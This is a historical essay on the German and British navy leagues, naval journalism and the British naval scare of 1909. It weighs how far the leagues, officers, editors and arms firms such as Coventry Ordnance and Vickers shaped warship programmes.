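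Diziol opens his book with a Saturday evening in June 1912 in Weiltingen, a Franconian village of about a thousand people. Karl Ebert, an office manager for an electrical company and secretary of the league's district association, had travelled some ninety kilometres from Nuremberg to speak to the local branch at the inn. The men asked him about careers in the navy, relations with England, the coming battle in the North Sea and the sinking of the *Titanic*. The village clergyman had prepared a list of questions. Ebert wrote afterwards that he had drunk well over his beer budget by the time they broke up after midnight.

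Eley thought that most ordinary members took little interest unless there was a show, such as a film or a trip to the fleet, and that a small group of activists kept the league going. Diziol gives the members a larger role. According to Hering's account of the findings, the branches and the leadership influenced each other, and much of the league's picture of the navy, with its cheerful young sailors and its promise of a German future overseas, came from discussion among members that headquarters did not direct. Membership also let people of modest standing meet their social superiors and feel part of a national elite.

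Hering supervised the dissertation behind the book, so his praise of it is hardly impartial. Diziol also had to work largely from regional archives, where local initiative is bound to be most visible, because the records of the Berlin headquarters have disappeared. Even so, a purely manufactured movement would probably not have kept a village inn full until midnight fourteen years after its founding. The men of Weiltingen could make a deputy hesitate to oppose the fleet, but they had no say in how many battleships Tirpitz asked for, which the league's national leaders at least tried to influence.

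### Keim against the Navy Office

August Keim, a retired general, had learned political campaigning in the government's service when he ran the publicity for the army bill of 1892–93. He was the league's secretary by October 1900. From 1905 to January 1908, under Keim and its president, Prince Otto zu Salm-Horstmar, the league was in what Ellerbrock and Giese call its radical nationalist phase.

The League's main demand was a "third double squadron". If it had matched the one added in 1900, it would have required nineteen more battleships, raising the total from 38 to 57. Ellerbrock believes that this would have brought Germany level with Britain, and that neither Tirpitz nor the Kaiser could support something so provocative.

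For 1906, the Navy Office already planned to ask again for six large cruisers that the Reichstag had refused in 1900. The empire was heavily in debt, and Tirpitz preferred to increase the fleet in steps that the deputies would accept. The amendment of 1906 gave him the six cruisers and no extra battleships. Keim's demand may have helped by making this look moderate, but the fleet gained no ships beyond those the Navy Office had planned.

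The next quarrel was about party politics. In December 1906 the Reichstag refused more money for the war in South West Africa, now Namibia, where German troops were brutally suppressing the Herero and Nama peoples. The Kaiser dissolved the Reichstag, and in the election that followed, Keim urged the league's members to vote against both the Social Democrats and the Centre, the party whose votes had carried both naval laws. The Centre gained slightly in seats, and many Catholics in the league, especially in Bavaria, wanted Keim out.

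A cable from Berlin in the Wairarapa Age's *The German Navy League* (1908) describes Keim's campaign as "under the auspices" of the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow. If this is correct, Keim was helping the chancellor in an election while attacking a party that Tirpitz might need again, so he was not simply a nationalist rebel. Neither reading allows for this very well, because both tend to treat the government as one body with one policy. The chancellor and Tirpitz's Navy Office had different uses for the league.

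By the end of 1907 officials had lost patience with the league. In December, just after the Kaiser visited England, a Berlin newspaper published an officially inspired article condemning the league's anti-British propaganda, as Dominion's *A Secession* (1908) reported. On 11 January 1908 the semi-official *Norddeutsche Allgemeine Zeitung* announced that Prince Heinrich, with the Kaiser's agreement, would give up his patronage if Keim stayed, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *German Naval League* (1908). The league held an extraordinary meeting at Kassel on 19 January. The Otago Witness' *German Navy League* (1908) reported that the north German majority passed a vote of unbounded confidence in Keim and the rest of the executive, and that the Bavarians and other southern delegates walked out.

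The vote at Kassel supports Eley better than any other episode. The Navy Office had invented the league and the Kaiser's brother was its patron, yet it ignored a public warning from him and the Kaiser. But the defiance did not last. Keim resigned soon afterwards, and when the league met in Danzig in June he declined to take office again. The delegates resolved to keep out of party politics. The cable printed as *The Kaiser's Navy* adds that a senior official, Jagow, told them the government wanted the league to be independent and not to look like an appendage of the naval minister. His statement is hard to take entirely at face value, since he was himself an official and was presiding over the meeting.

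According to the same cable, the delegates elected Salm-Horstmar as president. If so, he did not stay long, because Hans von Koester, a retired grand admiral, took over the league that year and led it until 1920.

Both sides had always wanted Germany to have more ships. The Dominion (1908) reported that Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, whose withdrawal had deepened the crisis, said he would welcome every increase in the fleet and objected only to Keim's noisy and provocative methods. Members could be sincere navalists whether they obeyed the government or defied it, so the split is poor evidence that either group was merely following instructions.

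### The amendments of 1908 and 1912

The second amendment to the naval law was before the Reichstag during the same months. Keim's supporters wanted a larger fleet than the law allowed. Tirpitz's draft instead shortened the battleships' service lives, which sped up building without enlarging the fleet, and the deputies passed it unchanged while the league was busy with its own quarrel. Years of agitation may have encouraged Tirpitz to think he could order four ships a year until 1911 without much resistance. But he chose the method and the numbers, which suited his plans much better than Keim's.

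Koester's league could still make trouble for a chancellor. In August 1908 the Kaiser met King Edward VII at Kronberg, and the *Süddeutsche Reichskorrespondenz* hinted at a naval agreement with Britain. Krupp and Schweinburg had founded this news service ten years earlier, and it was generally taken to speak for Bülow. The Dutch chronicle *Duitsland weigert vermindering van vlootsterkte* records that the Navy League and the Pan-German League attacked the idea fiercely within days. The Navy League was now siding with the navy against the chancellor, whom it had helped at the navy's expense in 1907. Germany then publicly rejected any limit, but this is weak evidence of the league's influence because neither the Kaiser nor Tirpitz wanted to bargain over the fleet.

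The third amendment, which added three battleships to the schedule of 1908, is the best place to look for any effect the league had on the number of ships. *Tirpitz Triumphant?* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) puts the fleet's future strength at 61 capital ships, made up of 41 battleships and 20 large cruisers. The league did campaign for more ships. The Reichstag's index, published by the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek as *Flottenverein und Wehrverein*, lists eleven references to the league's work, which some speakers called "educational" and others "chauvinistic agitation". Six of these references fall in four consecutive sittings in the spring of 1912.

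But Tirpitz had strong reasons to want an amendment anyway, since building was otherwise due to fall to two large ships a year, well below the rate he considered necessary. The Moroccan crisis of 1911, in which Britain had backed France against Germany, also gave him an occasion for one, and the league had not created that crisis. The league's contribution in 1912, if any, was probably to make the increase easier to defend in the Reichstag. Hurd's remark that the league demanded what the government "wants to be asked for" describes the league fairly well in 1900 and again under Koester, but not in the years between.

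Even when the league was most independent of the government, then, it did not get the extra ships it demanded. The three battleships added in 1912 were far fewer than the nineteen Keim had wanted. By then Keim had turned to the army, founding the Army League (Wehrverein) in January 1912. It campaigned for more soldiers and so competed with Tirpitz for the same taxes.

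## What did the British navy leagues and naval journalists achieve?

In Britain, the organised demand for ships began with naval officers who went to the newspapers because their ministers would not spend more, whereas the German Navy League began as an idea inside a ministry. Three of these British campaigns had run before the first British navy league was founded in 1895, and a large increase in naval spending had followed each of them.

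### The newspaper campaign of 1884

In 1884 Lord Northbrook, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that he would not know how to spend a larger naval budget. This alarmed H. O. Arnold-Forster, a writer on defence, who took his worries to W. T. Stead, editor of the London evening paper the *Pall Mall Gazette*. On 15 September Stead began a series called "The Truth About the Navy". It argued that the fleet could not cope with two or more enemies at once and was short of small ships and overseas bases. Stead wanted at least £4 million added to a yearly budget of about £12.3 million. In December the government gave the navy an extra £5.5 million, though much of it was for dockyards.

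*The Admiralty, Popular Navalism, and the Journalist as Middleman, 1884-1914* (Cesario, 2016) traces where Stead got his facts. Reginald Brett, private secretary to the war minister, seems to have passed him official figures on trade routes. Rear-Admiral Anthony Hoskins read the articles before they appeared and thought they were not harsh enough. Stead's most useful informant was probably Captain John Fisher, who ran the navy's gunnery school and met him secretly at country railway stations. Fisher risked his career by doing so, and Stead did not tell the story until 1903.

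Stead wrote in the 1890s that the navy's senior admiral, Sir Astley Cooper Key, had told him the Board of Admiralty had done everything short of resigning and could not get a penny. Stead had a strong motive to exaggerate his achievement, so politicians' private remarks at the time are better evidence. Hugh Childers, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, noted considerable approval for the *Gazette*'s demand. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, a junior Admiralty minister, thought the excitement was mostly confined to London but that the country was anxious enough to stop the government from shelving the question. Ministers had apparently refused the admirals in private and then gave way once the newspapers took up the case, so the campaign very probably changed government spending. By 1887, however, ministers were quietly cutting the naval estimates again.

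### Beresford, the City and the Naval Defence Act

Lord Charles Beresford, a naval captain and Conservative MP, had become a national hero at the bombardment of Alexandria in 1882, partly because a correspondent of *The Times* was aboard his gunboat. In 1886 he joined the Board of Admiralty and proposed a naval intelligence department. His colleagues turned the idea down, and his memorandum then appeared in the *Pall Mall Gazette*. Beresford said a messenger had stolen it. The Board soon agreed to create the department but then cut the officers' salaries. In January 1888 Beresford resigned over the cuts and took his complaints to the public.

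On 10 May 1888 a group of officers and City businessmen, led by Beresford and Admiral Sir Geoffrey Phipps Hornby, placed a notice in *The Times* headed "Strictly non-political". In it they said the navy was inadequate, the country was unprepared for war and an enemy could destroy British commerce. Keeling, in *Great Britain's Danger*, describes the public meeting that followed, at which officers blamed party government for the state of the fleet. Almost everyone there belonged to the military, naval or commercial elite, and few had come from outside London. But the organisers presented themselves as experts with no party interest, which made it hard for ministers to dismiss them.

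In December 1888 Lord George Hamilton, the First Lord, was still telling the Commons that the navy needed no more battleships. By January, according to Keeling, the government had drawn up plans for what became the Naval Defence Act, which provided seventy ships for £21.5 million. Beresford claims in his 1914 memoirs that he warned the Chancellor, George Goschen, that he would ask for seventy ships costing £20 million, and that Goschen told him he would not get three. This account deserves some suspicion, because Beresford published it 25 years later and his figures match the Act so closely. But Hamilton's public refusal shows that the government changed its mind within a few months, and it did so under pressure.

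Pressure also came from outside Beresford's campaign. Queen Victoria had complained that Hamilton was not strong enough, and in February 1889 Parliament received a damning report on the previous summer's manoeuvres. Its authors, three admirals not known as campaigners, blamed a shortage of smaller ships. If Keeling's date is right, the report was published too late to cause the decision, although ministers may well have read it earlier.

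Keeling also cites several naval historians who have found little reason for the alarm of 1888 and call the idea of British weakness a myth. If they are right, foreign shipbuilding alone cannot explain such a large programme, and the campaign deserves more of the credit. O'Shea (2017), in *The Anatomy of Panic*, thinks how campaigners used the fear matters more than whether it was justified. He argues that any British government would have kept a powerful navy, but that its size and composition owed a great deal to public agitation.

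The third campaign, in the winter of 1893–94, followed the accidental sinking of the battleship *Victoria* and news that Russia would station a fleet in the Mediterranean. Beresford asked for £25 million, and *The Times* reported that Britain had fallen below the two-power standard. Meanwhile the four admirals on the Board of Admiralty, including Fisher, threatened to resign. William Gladstone, the prime minister, refused the increase they wanted and retired in March 1894. Days later the cabinet approved seven battleships, thirty cruisers and over a hundred smaller craft for more than £31 million.

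Earl Spencer, the First Lord, had complained in a January letter, quoted by O'Shea, that whatever he did would "be claimed as the result of the scare", though he had been willing all along. Ministers do not like to admit that newspapers have pushed them, so his letter probably understates the effect. But it is a reason not to credit a campaign with every ship that followed it. The admirals' threat probably mattered most in 1894, and the newspapers helped by making it harder for Gladstone's supporters to hold out.

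### The Navy League

The British Navy League grew out of another series in the *Pall Mall Gazette*, written in the autumn of 1894 by the military journalist Spenser Wilkinson. He argued that organising votes was the way to get an effective navy in Britain. The league held its first formal meeting in January 1895 and chose Hornby as president. In its constitution, it promised to spread information about the navy, to press the subject on parliamentary candidates and to stay "absolutely distinct from all Party politics". Wilkinson also wanted the league to demand a proper planning staff for the Admiralty. Other members thought this politically unwise, and he left in 1896.

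The league especially wanted to reach working men, whom it suspected of caring too little about the empire, and its journal advised members to tackle them on trains and omnibuses. But by 1900 it had only about 14,000 members, most of them middle class. It was better at ceremonies, and from 1895 it decorated Nelson's Column every October for Trafalgar Day, while branches held their own celebrations. It also sent speakers to schools, ran essay competitions and distributed a wall map of the empire that became a common sight in classrooms and railway stations.

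The Navy League's attempts to influence elections went badly. In June 1895 it began asking candidates to support whatever naval estimates the Admiralty thought adequate. In 1900 it published an alarming manifesto just before the general election, and Joseph Chamberlain, a leading minister, mocked it in a speech. When a Hampstead seat fell vacant in 1902, the league's committee backed Beresford as the Conservative candidate, although his Liberal opponent was a member of the league and Beresford was not. Beresford then withdrew. By then the Admiralty had refused the league's offer of a fifty-guinea prize for the best-shooting ship in the fleet, and one naval officer had complained of its habit of sending men through the streets with exaggerated claims on boards. For several years after 1902 the league largely stopped criticising naval policy and concentrated on public education.

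### What a branch did in Worcester

*Empire, Community, and the Limits of 'Sea-Mindedness'* (Fleming 2023) shows that the Navy League's branch in Worcester, a cathedral city 60 to 70 miles from the sea, owed its existence mainly to one clergyman, C. Poyntz Sanderson. The local chamber of commerce had received the league coolly in January 1896. That December Sanderson gave a free lantern lecture in a schoolroom. He had publicised it in a letter to a local newspaper, in which he also pointed out that three quarters of the country's bread came by sea. Sixty people came to the branch's first quarterly meeting in April 1897, and by July 1899 the branch had 150 members. Only 26 were full members, including two mayors, a general and two canons of the cathedral. The other 124 were associates, who paid less.

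In 1900 the branch collected £32 4s in subscriptions and sent £15 of it to London. Fleming gives the full subscription as one shilling, but 141 members paying a shilling or less could not have produced that sum. A guinea for full members and a shilling for associates would have raised about £33. If those were the rates, about two dozen well-off people provided most of the money.

The Worcester branch had most success in schools, where its members often sat on the governing bodies. It gave out flags, sent lecturers and awarded an essay prize, and in 1905 more than a thousand Worcester schoolchildren took part in Trafalgar Day. In nearby Leamington, the school board refused a similar request on the casting vote of its chairman, a Nonconformist minister. During the 1900 election, the Worcester branch asked candidates across the county whether they supported the league's aims. The local press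 printed four replies, all favourable. These were probably of little use to the league, since the candidates did not have to promise a particular number of ships.

Membership stayed at around 150, and the branch declined after Sanderson left in 1902. In 1906 the few people at a meeting decided to concentrate on schools. Most people in Worcester seem to have agreed that Britain needed a strong navy, but this gave them little reason to pay a subscription. Other causes offered more to do. The National Service League, for example, wanted compulsory military training, and 500 people took part in a shooting competition when Lord Roberts, a hero of the Boer War, visited the county for the league in 1907.

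Distance from the sea cannot explain the Worcester branch's decline, because other branches well inland fared better. The Cheltenham branch grew from 75 members to 300 in the two years after its foundation in 1908, and the Birmingham branch had 617 members by 1913.

### How officers, journalists and politicians worked together

Cesario uses the term "directed navalism" for co-operation between senior serving officers, naval journalists and politicians. Officers had the facts but were not supposed to criticise the Admiralty in public. Journalists could publish the facts without naming their source, and Members of Parliament could put them to ministers, who then had to answer.

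A visit to the Mediterranean Fleet in June 1901 shows how this worked. Fisher, who commanded the fleet, and his deputy, Beresford, hosted Robert Yerburgh, a Conservative MP and president of the Navy League, and Arnold White, a *Daily Mail* journalist and member of the league's committee. Fisher afterwards sent White notes on the weakness of the fleet, which White tidied up and published in the *National Review* as his own article. Fisher congratulated him, and the league set aside £200 to publicise the article's main points. Fisher also suggested that Beresford leave his post and repeat the claims in the Commons. He explained that officials could simply deny the claims if White or Yerburgh made them, but could hardly contradict an admiral who had just served in the fleet.

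The method had risks. When the league took up one of Fisher's technical complaints, a shortage of gyroscopes, an MP asked whether its members knew what a gyroscope was. White's dealings with Beresford that summer led to an official investigation into a breach of secrecy, and most serving officers kept away from the league for years afterwards. Fisher carried on more discreetly. After becoming First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy, in 1904, he used friendly journalists to defend his officer training reforms, the redistribution of the fleet and the *Dreadnought*. From 1908 his allies included J. L. Garvin, the influential editor of the *Observer*.

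Cesario considers 1902 to 1907 the most successful years for directed navalism. That may be true of Fisher's reforms, but not of the number of ships. Spending on new construction fell for two years after 1906–07, and the 1908–09 programme contained only two dreadnoughts. Fisher, who had demanded money as an outsider, was now in charge of saving it, and his friends in the press could hardly accuse the Admiralty of neglect while he was running it.

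### The quarrel over Fisher

Fisher's enemies accused him of weakening the navy around the world to save money for the Liberal government that took office in December 1905. Two members of the Navy League's committee, Harold Wyatt and Lionel Horton-Smith, wanted the league to join the attack. Their colleagues refused, and one, Sir Frederick Pollock, remarked that the league's formal opinion carried "next to no weight" even in England.

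The dissidents forced a special meeting in July 1907. They won the vote in the hall by 87 to 73, but lost by 897 to 559 once the league had counted absent members' votes. In January 1908 they launched the Imperial Maritime League. *The Imperial Maritime League* (Fleming, 2016) describes the new league's politics as radical right: its leaders saw state, nation and race as closely linked, constantly predicted disaster and treated Liberals as unpatriotic. In an 1899 article, Wyatt had presented war as the supreme test of a nation's value. Rudyard Kipling and Arthur Conan Doyle lent their names to the new league, as did George Wyndham, the politician behind the 1909 slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

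The new league collected £777 in subscriptions in its first year, which Fleming thinks may mean about 900 members. Wyatt and Horton-Smith expected campaigns to bring in recruits and did little to build branches. In 1912 the league had only a dozen, nearly all in London. In 1909 it gathered 140,203 signatures against the People's Budget, and the following year it proposed borrowing £100 million for defence instead of raising taxes. It had more success campaigning against the Declaration of London, a 1909 international agreement on blockade and the seizure of cargoes in wartime. The House of Lords rejected the related bill in December 1911, though this added no ships to the navy.

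The league was founded to bring Fisher down, but it may once have protected the naval budget by accident. Early in 1908 it invited Lord Esher, who as Reginald Brett had helped Stead in 1884, to join. Esher declined in a public letter, saying that everyone in Germany would welcome Fisher's fall. The Kaiser took this up with Lord Tweedmouth, the First Lord, and the resulting embarrassment contributed to Tweedmouth's removal. Fleming concludes that the affair shifted the demand for savings from the navy to the army.

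The Imperial Maritime League had 1,460 members by July 1914 and closed in 1921. Fleming dismisses its claims to have changed Admiralty policy, because ministers and admirals had their own reasons for the decisions it boasted about. In his view, it mattered mainly because its competition made the Navy League reorganise, give MPs a larger role and criticise ministers more openly.

### The British and German leagues

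The British Navy League had about 100,000 members across the empire by 1914 (Cesario gives 120,000), while its German counterpart had about 330,000 individual members. The British league's journal admitted in May 1914 that the comparison was disappointing. Both leagues drew mainly on the middle classes and used local notables to attract them. But the German league had the Kaiser's brother as patron and the Navy Office's support, while the Admiralty would not even let the British league give a shooting prize.

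The Admiralty ran some publicity of its own. It took journalists on manoeuvres from 1888, and a naval exhibition in London in 1891 drew about 2.3 million visitors. But the Admiralty had much less control over its officers than Tirpitz had over his. The News Office vetted what German officers published, while British officers regularly gave newspapers material for attacks on their own ministers.

### Officers and editors or the leagues?

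Before 1909 the informal network of officers and editors influenced shipbuilding much more than the leagues did. The increases of 1884, 1889 and 1894 all came before the Navy League existed. In each case the officers had inside knowledge, and some sat on, or had just left, the Board that advised the cabinet. The league had neither advantage, and for several years after 1902 it hardly tried to influence the programme.

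The best evidence of the league's influence is a letter Fisher wrote to White in February 1901. He said that the naval estimates would have been lower without outside influence, and thanked White and Yerburgh for their part. But Fisher wanted more help from both men, so he had good reason to flatter them, and he did not name any ship that the Admiralty had added because of the league.

The network could not repeat its early successes once its members fell out. By 1908 Fisher and Beresford were attacking each other through rival newspapers, and many of the middle-ranking officers who had once given the press information had lost patience with both. The Navy League had meanwhile recovered some confidence. In June it announced that 75 MPs had joined, including Liberals, and that autumn it urged Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, to challenge the government over the navy.

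## Who caused the British naval scare of 1909?

In the autumn of 1908, while the Navy League was urging Balfour to challenge the government, the Admiralty heard from Berlin that Germany had promised contracts for battleships months ahead of schedule. By July 1909 Britain had committed itself to eight dreadnoughts in one year, after two the year before. Seligmann (2010) showed in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the Admiralty's records point mostly to people other than the manufacturer H. H. Mulliner, including a director of a much bigger arms firm. Critics of the arms trade have long blamed the scare on Mulliner, who boasted of his part in it.

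### From two dreadnoughts to eight

The cabinet had kept the 1908–09 programme small to save money. The junior Sea Lords, the naval members of the Board of Admiralty below Fisher, had protested in December 1907 and pushed a reluctant Fisher into signing their memorandum. When Herbert Asquith became prime minister in April 1908, he chose Reginald McKenna as First Lord largely because McKenna had been a strict economiser at the Treasury. McKenna changed sides within weeks, and on 5 May Fisher told Lord Esher that he had agreed to "eat every word" he had said against naval spending and to accept a big programme for 1909. Nobody in London had yet heard of any early German contracts, but the Reichstag had recently raised German building to four large ships a year, so Britain would probably have ordered more than two in 1909 anyway.

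Rumours of extra German ships began in Berlin in late July. On 13 October the *Berliner Tageblatt* newspaper reported that builders already had orders for two battleships of the 1909–10 programme, although these orders should not have been placed before 1 April. Captain Herbert Heath, who reported on the German navy as naval attaché at the British embassy, confirmed the story and added in November that the yards were collecting materials.

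McKenna and the Sea Lords asked the cabinet for six dreadnoughts and later for eight. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill, then at the Board of Trade, thought four were enough. On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords signed a statement that the German acceleration was real. They let it be known that they would resign together if ministers ignored them, and McKenna was prepared to resign too. The cabinet settled on four dreadnoughts, with power to prepare for four more if necessary.

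The *Dominion* reported that McKenna told the Commons on 16 March that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine, and possibly four more by April 1912. Balfour replied with higher figures. Asquith then said that Germany had ordered four ships early and might have laid some of them down. The Conservative MP Arthur Lee later quoted his words back at him, as recorded in Hansard's *vote of censure*. The opposition took up Wyndham's slogan "We want eight", and Garvin campaigned in the *Observer* for all eight ships.

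Lee moved the vote of censure on 29 March, and the Commons rejected it by a majority of 218, according to *The Navy*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. Croydon voted the same day in a by-election caused by the death of its MP, H. O. Arnold-Forster, whose worries had set off Stead's campaign in 1884. The Conservatives campaigned largely on the navy and held the seat with a much larger majority, an unpleasant result for Liberal MPs with small majorities. On 26 July McKenna announced that the four contingent ships would go ahead.

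### The forecasts and the outcome

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | German dreadnoughts expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Lords | January 1909 | 17, possibly 21, by April 1912 | 10 |
| McKenna | 16 March 1909 | 13 early in 1911 | 5 |
| McKenna | 16 March 1909 | 17 by April 1912 | 10 |
| Balfour | 16 March 1909 | up to 25 in 1912 | 10 in the spring |

The figure of ten comes from Seligmann. The figure of five and Balfour's figure of 25 come from a June 1912 article in *The Economist*, which *The Naval Scare of 1909*, on Papers Past, reprints. Asquith called Balfour's highest figures physically impossible during the scare.

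The Admiralty's numbers are fairly easy to explain. The German programmes up to 1909–10 contained 13 dreadnoughts. To have 17 by April 1912, Germany would also have had to finish the four ships it was due to order in April 1910. To have 21, it would have had to finish the four due to be ordered in April 1911 as well.

British ministers thought Germany had ordered four ships early, when it had promised contracts for only two. But their error about building speed mattered much more. Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, wrote in October 1908 that Germany could finish its ships in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months. At that pace, even if Germany had ordered all four ships in November 1908, they would have been ready between November 1911 and March 1912. Germany would then have had 13 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, the same number the Admiralty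 had expected before the scare. Ordering the next four equally early would have added no ships until November 1912.

### What Mulliner told the Admiralty

Mulliner managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, a newcomer to the heavy-gun business. On 11 May 1906 he wrote to a general at the War Office that Krupp was spending enormous sums on plant to make large naval guns and mountings quickly. Mountings, the machinery that carries and turns the guns, took longer to build than a ship's hull, so they limited how fast a country could produce dreadnoughts. The general passed the letter to the Admiralty, and Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, wrote on it that confirmation from "an unprejudiced source" was desirable. The London *Standard* published part of the letter in June 1909. In the cabled version, printed as *Armoury of the World* (Papers Past), Mulliner wrote that Krupp's extensions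 would allow an output "far in excess of the whole capacity of Britain".

*Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, on the peace campaigners' website Arming All Sides, tells the usual story against Mulliner. In this account, he had idle machinery, so he pestered the government for three years with tales of secret German shipbuilding. On 3 March 1909 he got into 10 Downing Street, and ten days later the government published much larger naval estimates.

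Mulliner did have a commercial motive. According to Hansard (1909), an MP complained that July that Coventry had received no orders for heavy mountings and that valuable plant was idle, and McKenna could cite only a trial order for guns. But by 3 March Heath had been reporting early contracts for more than four months, and the Sea Lords had issued their ultimatum in January. The published part of Mulliner's 1906 letter also concerns Krupp's workshops, not secret orders for ships, and its account of them was broadly accurate. Krupp spent more than 28 million marks (about £1.4 million) expanding its Essen works between 1903 and 1908.

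Seligmann goes further and doubts that Mulliner told the Admiralty much it did not know. In December 1909 Rear-Admiral John Jellicoe wrote that the Admiralty had known of the extensions in 1905. His statement is not conclusive, because the Admiralty was then defending itself against the charge of ignoring Mulliner, and the paper that would prove it has disappeared. Jackson's request for confirmation also suggests that he, at least, had not heard of the extensions. But the attaché Philip Dumas saw rebuilding all over the Essen works that September, and when Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, Slade noted that Mulliner was only confirming earlier reports. McKenna told the Commons in March 1909 that Krupp needed a large expansion just to carry out the German programme of 1908 (Hansard, 1909).

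Most of the evidence for Mulliner's importance comes from Mulliner himself. He lost his post in 1909 and began writing to *The Times* in August, complaining that the Admiralty had ignored his warning until he went to the government himself, as Papers Past's *German Naval Activity* reported. In December he claimed that his interviews with ministers in February had persuaded the government to accept his conclusions, according to the Gisborne Times (1909). He also accused the Admiralty of forcing him out by refusing to give contracts to his firm, according to The Spectator (1909). This grievance gave him a strong motive to exaggerate his service to the country.

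The Conservatives found Mulliner useful in the January 1910 election campaign. Lord Cawdor, a former First Lord, hinted that those who had neglected the warning might deserve impeachment. Papers Past's *To-day's Cables* reports that Beresford told an audience in Hull that the Coventry firm had reported accelerated German shipbuilding as early as May 1906, a claim that goes further than the published letter. Opponents of the arms trade later accepted Mulliner's account of his own influence but drew the opposite moral. In 1914 the Labour MP Philip Snowden mocked ministers for giving interviews to "commercial travellers and touts".

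A Royal Commission on private arms manufacture re-examined the case in 1935. In May 1936 Lloyd George told it that armaments firms had given a cabinet committee secret information that swayed ministers and proved completely wrong, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Arms Manufacture* (1936). He had sat in that cabinet, so his testimony is good evidence that ministers listened to contractors. But he had already called the reports "false information to frighten us" on 3 January 1909, two months before Mulliner went to Downing Street. The commission did not think that private manufacture had led to great abuse, according to an advance account in Papers Past's *British Findings*.

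### The attachés and Trevor Dawson

In 1935, while the commission was at work, the retired Admiralty official Sir Vincent Baddeley recalled that the most important sources in 1909 had been the naval attaché and Trevor Dawson of Vickers. He was describing events from 26 years earlier, but naming a Vickers director was not an obvious way to protect the Admiralty's reputation, and Seligmann finds that the surviving reports support Baddeley's account.

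The attachés had reported on Germany's industrial capacity for years. In October 1906 Dumas estimated that six yards could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship in two years if told to hurry. In August 1907 he saw two workshops of 22,000 square metres each under construction at Krupp. By July 1908 Slade believed that Germany could soon lay down eight or nine battleships a year, whereas an Admiralty estimate that May had put Britain's maximum at six. These reports caused little alarm while Germany seemed to be keeping to its published programme, but the estimates became frightening when Heath reported early contracts.

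Dawson left the navy in 1896 to join Vickers and by 1909 was one of its senior managers. He travelled for the Admiralty, passed on what Vickers learned through its business and ran agents in Germany. In late February 1909 he went to look at two yards that the Admiralty suspected of starting ships early. Blohm & Voss in Hamburg let him into the commercial part of its yard, from which he could see the rest. He reported that the yard had laid down no additional warships but was hurrying one ship along, and that its plating shop seemed busier than the known orders required.

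The Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in without a written order from the navy minister. He walked out on the harbour ice instead and saw the keel of a large battleship on a slip that a small cruiser had just left. The contract for the battleship was not due until 1 April. He reported this to McKenna on 1 March. In June he added that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of the year. That was about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

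Vickers stood to gain at least as much from a larger programme as Coventry did. McKenna said in May 1909 that only two British firms made gun mountings, according to the Gisborne Times' *The British Navy* (1909). These were Vickers and Armstrong, so Vickers could expect work from almost any increase. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis note Dawson's complaint after the Boer War that Vickers had extended its works for the government and then received practically no more orders. Jackson's objection to Mulliner therefore applied equally to Dawson. Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because he had been a naval officer.

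Dawson's direct observations were reliable. He would probably not have reported that Blohm & Voss had no extra ships if he had been inventing threats, and the Germans later admitted that Schichau had started early. His nickel figures are weaker evidence, since Krupp also made guns for the army and for export, and the published programme already required four large ships a year. Dawson's interest is more likely to have affected what he looked for than what he reported. He went to Germany to find signs of haste, and neither he nor the Admiralty seems to have looked very hard for causes of delay.

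Other businessmen contributed to the scare. In December 1908 a representative of Erhardt, a German competitor of Krupp, told the British military attaché in Constantinople that Krupp was equipping itself for the sudden creation of a fleet at least equal to Britain's. Lloyd George's phrase "contractors' gossip" fairly describes this claim, but not Heath's reports, which came earlier and were right about the contracts.

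### Why early contracts did not produce early ships

At the end of March 1909 Tirpitz told the Reichstag that the previous autumn he had promised Schichau the contract for a battleship, later named *Oldenburg*, and Blohm & Voss the contract for a battle cruiser, later named *Goeben*. He said he had wanted a better price, and that Schichau had started work early to avoid having to discharge workers. The firms knew they would get no money until the Reichstag had voted it, and the Navy Office expected delivery of the ships 36 months after 1 April 1909.

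Tirpitz would have wanted an innocent explanation whether or not it was true, but neither ship entered service early. The Admiralty had also heard much the same explanation eight months before. Dumas wrote in 1909 that he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to give their yards work during a depression. This was a later recollection, but on 14 August 1908 Fisher told McKenna of a report that Germany would lay down an extra dreadnought because of "slackness of work in German dockyards". By the following January, the Sea Lords saw this early building as part of an attempt to overtake the Royal Navy.

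They had reasons for their distrust. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, so his assurances about completion dates now counted for little. Schichau refused to admit either Heath or Dawson. Lee pointed out that the first instalments in the German budget for these ships were larger than those for British ships that would take less than two years to build, and Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, agreed that such slow construction did not seem to need so much money. "We must have a large margin against lying!" Fisher wrote to the King's assistant private secretary.

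The Admiralty was probably wrong about how fast Germany could build warships because its informants reported the excellent machinery and good organisation they saw. They could not easily tell that the German Navy Office was changing designs after work had begun, correcting avoidable mistakes and inspecting important parts late. Armour plates also usually arrived late, and because Krupp and its partner Dillingen made almost all the navy's armour, the Navy Office had no other supplier to turn to. Tirpitz had long been annoyed at how slowly his ships were built.

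Grey had told the Germans in early January that Britain had news of an acceleration and would probably raise its estimates. They replied that they had promised two contracts early but would not have 13 dreadnoughts ready before the end of 1912, and Grey read this reply to the Commons on 29 March. The German forecast was much more accurate than any the British had made. Grey accepted it as an honest statement of present intentions but noted that they could change. He wanted the two navies to exchange information directly, because assurances that passed through several ministries and an ambassador would never settle doubts about building speed.

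### Did the Admiralty believe its own figures?

Some contemporaries thought the scare was a fraud on the taxpayer. The 1912 article in *The Economist* says the arms trade needed an annual panic, with a bigger one every three or four years. But nearly all its evidence concerns McKenna and his intelligence department, and it does not name a single firm.

Later historians have made the case more carefully. A. J. A. Morris wrote in *The Scaremongers* that the fears rested on "assumption and suspicion" rather than irrefutable evidence. Nicholas Lambert has argued more generally that the Admiralty worried less about Germany than many historians suppose, and exploited public fear of Germany for political and budgetary advantage.

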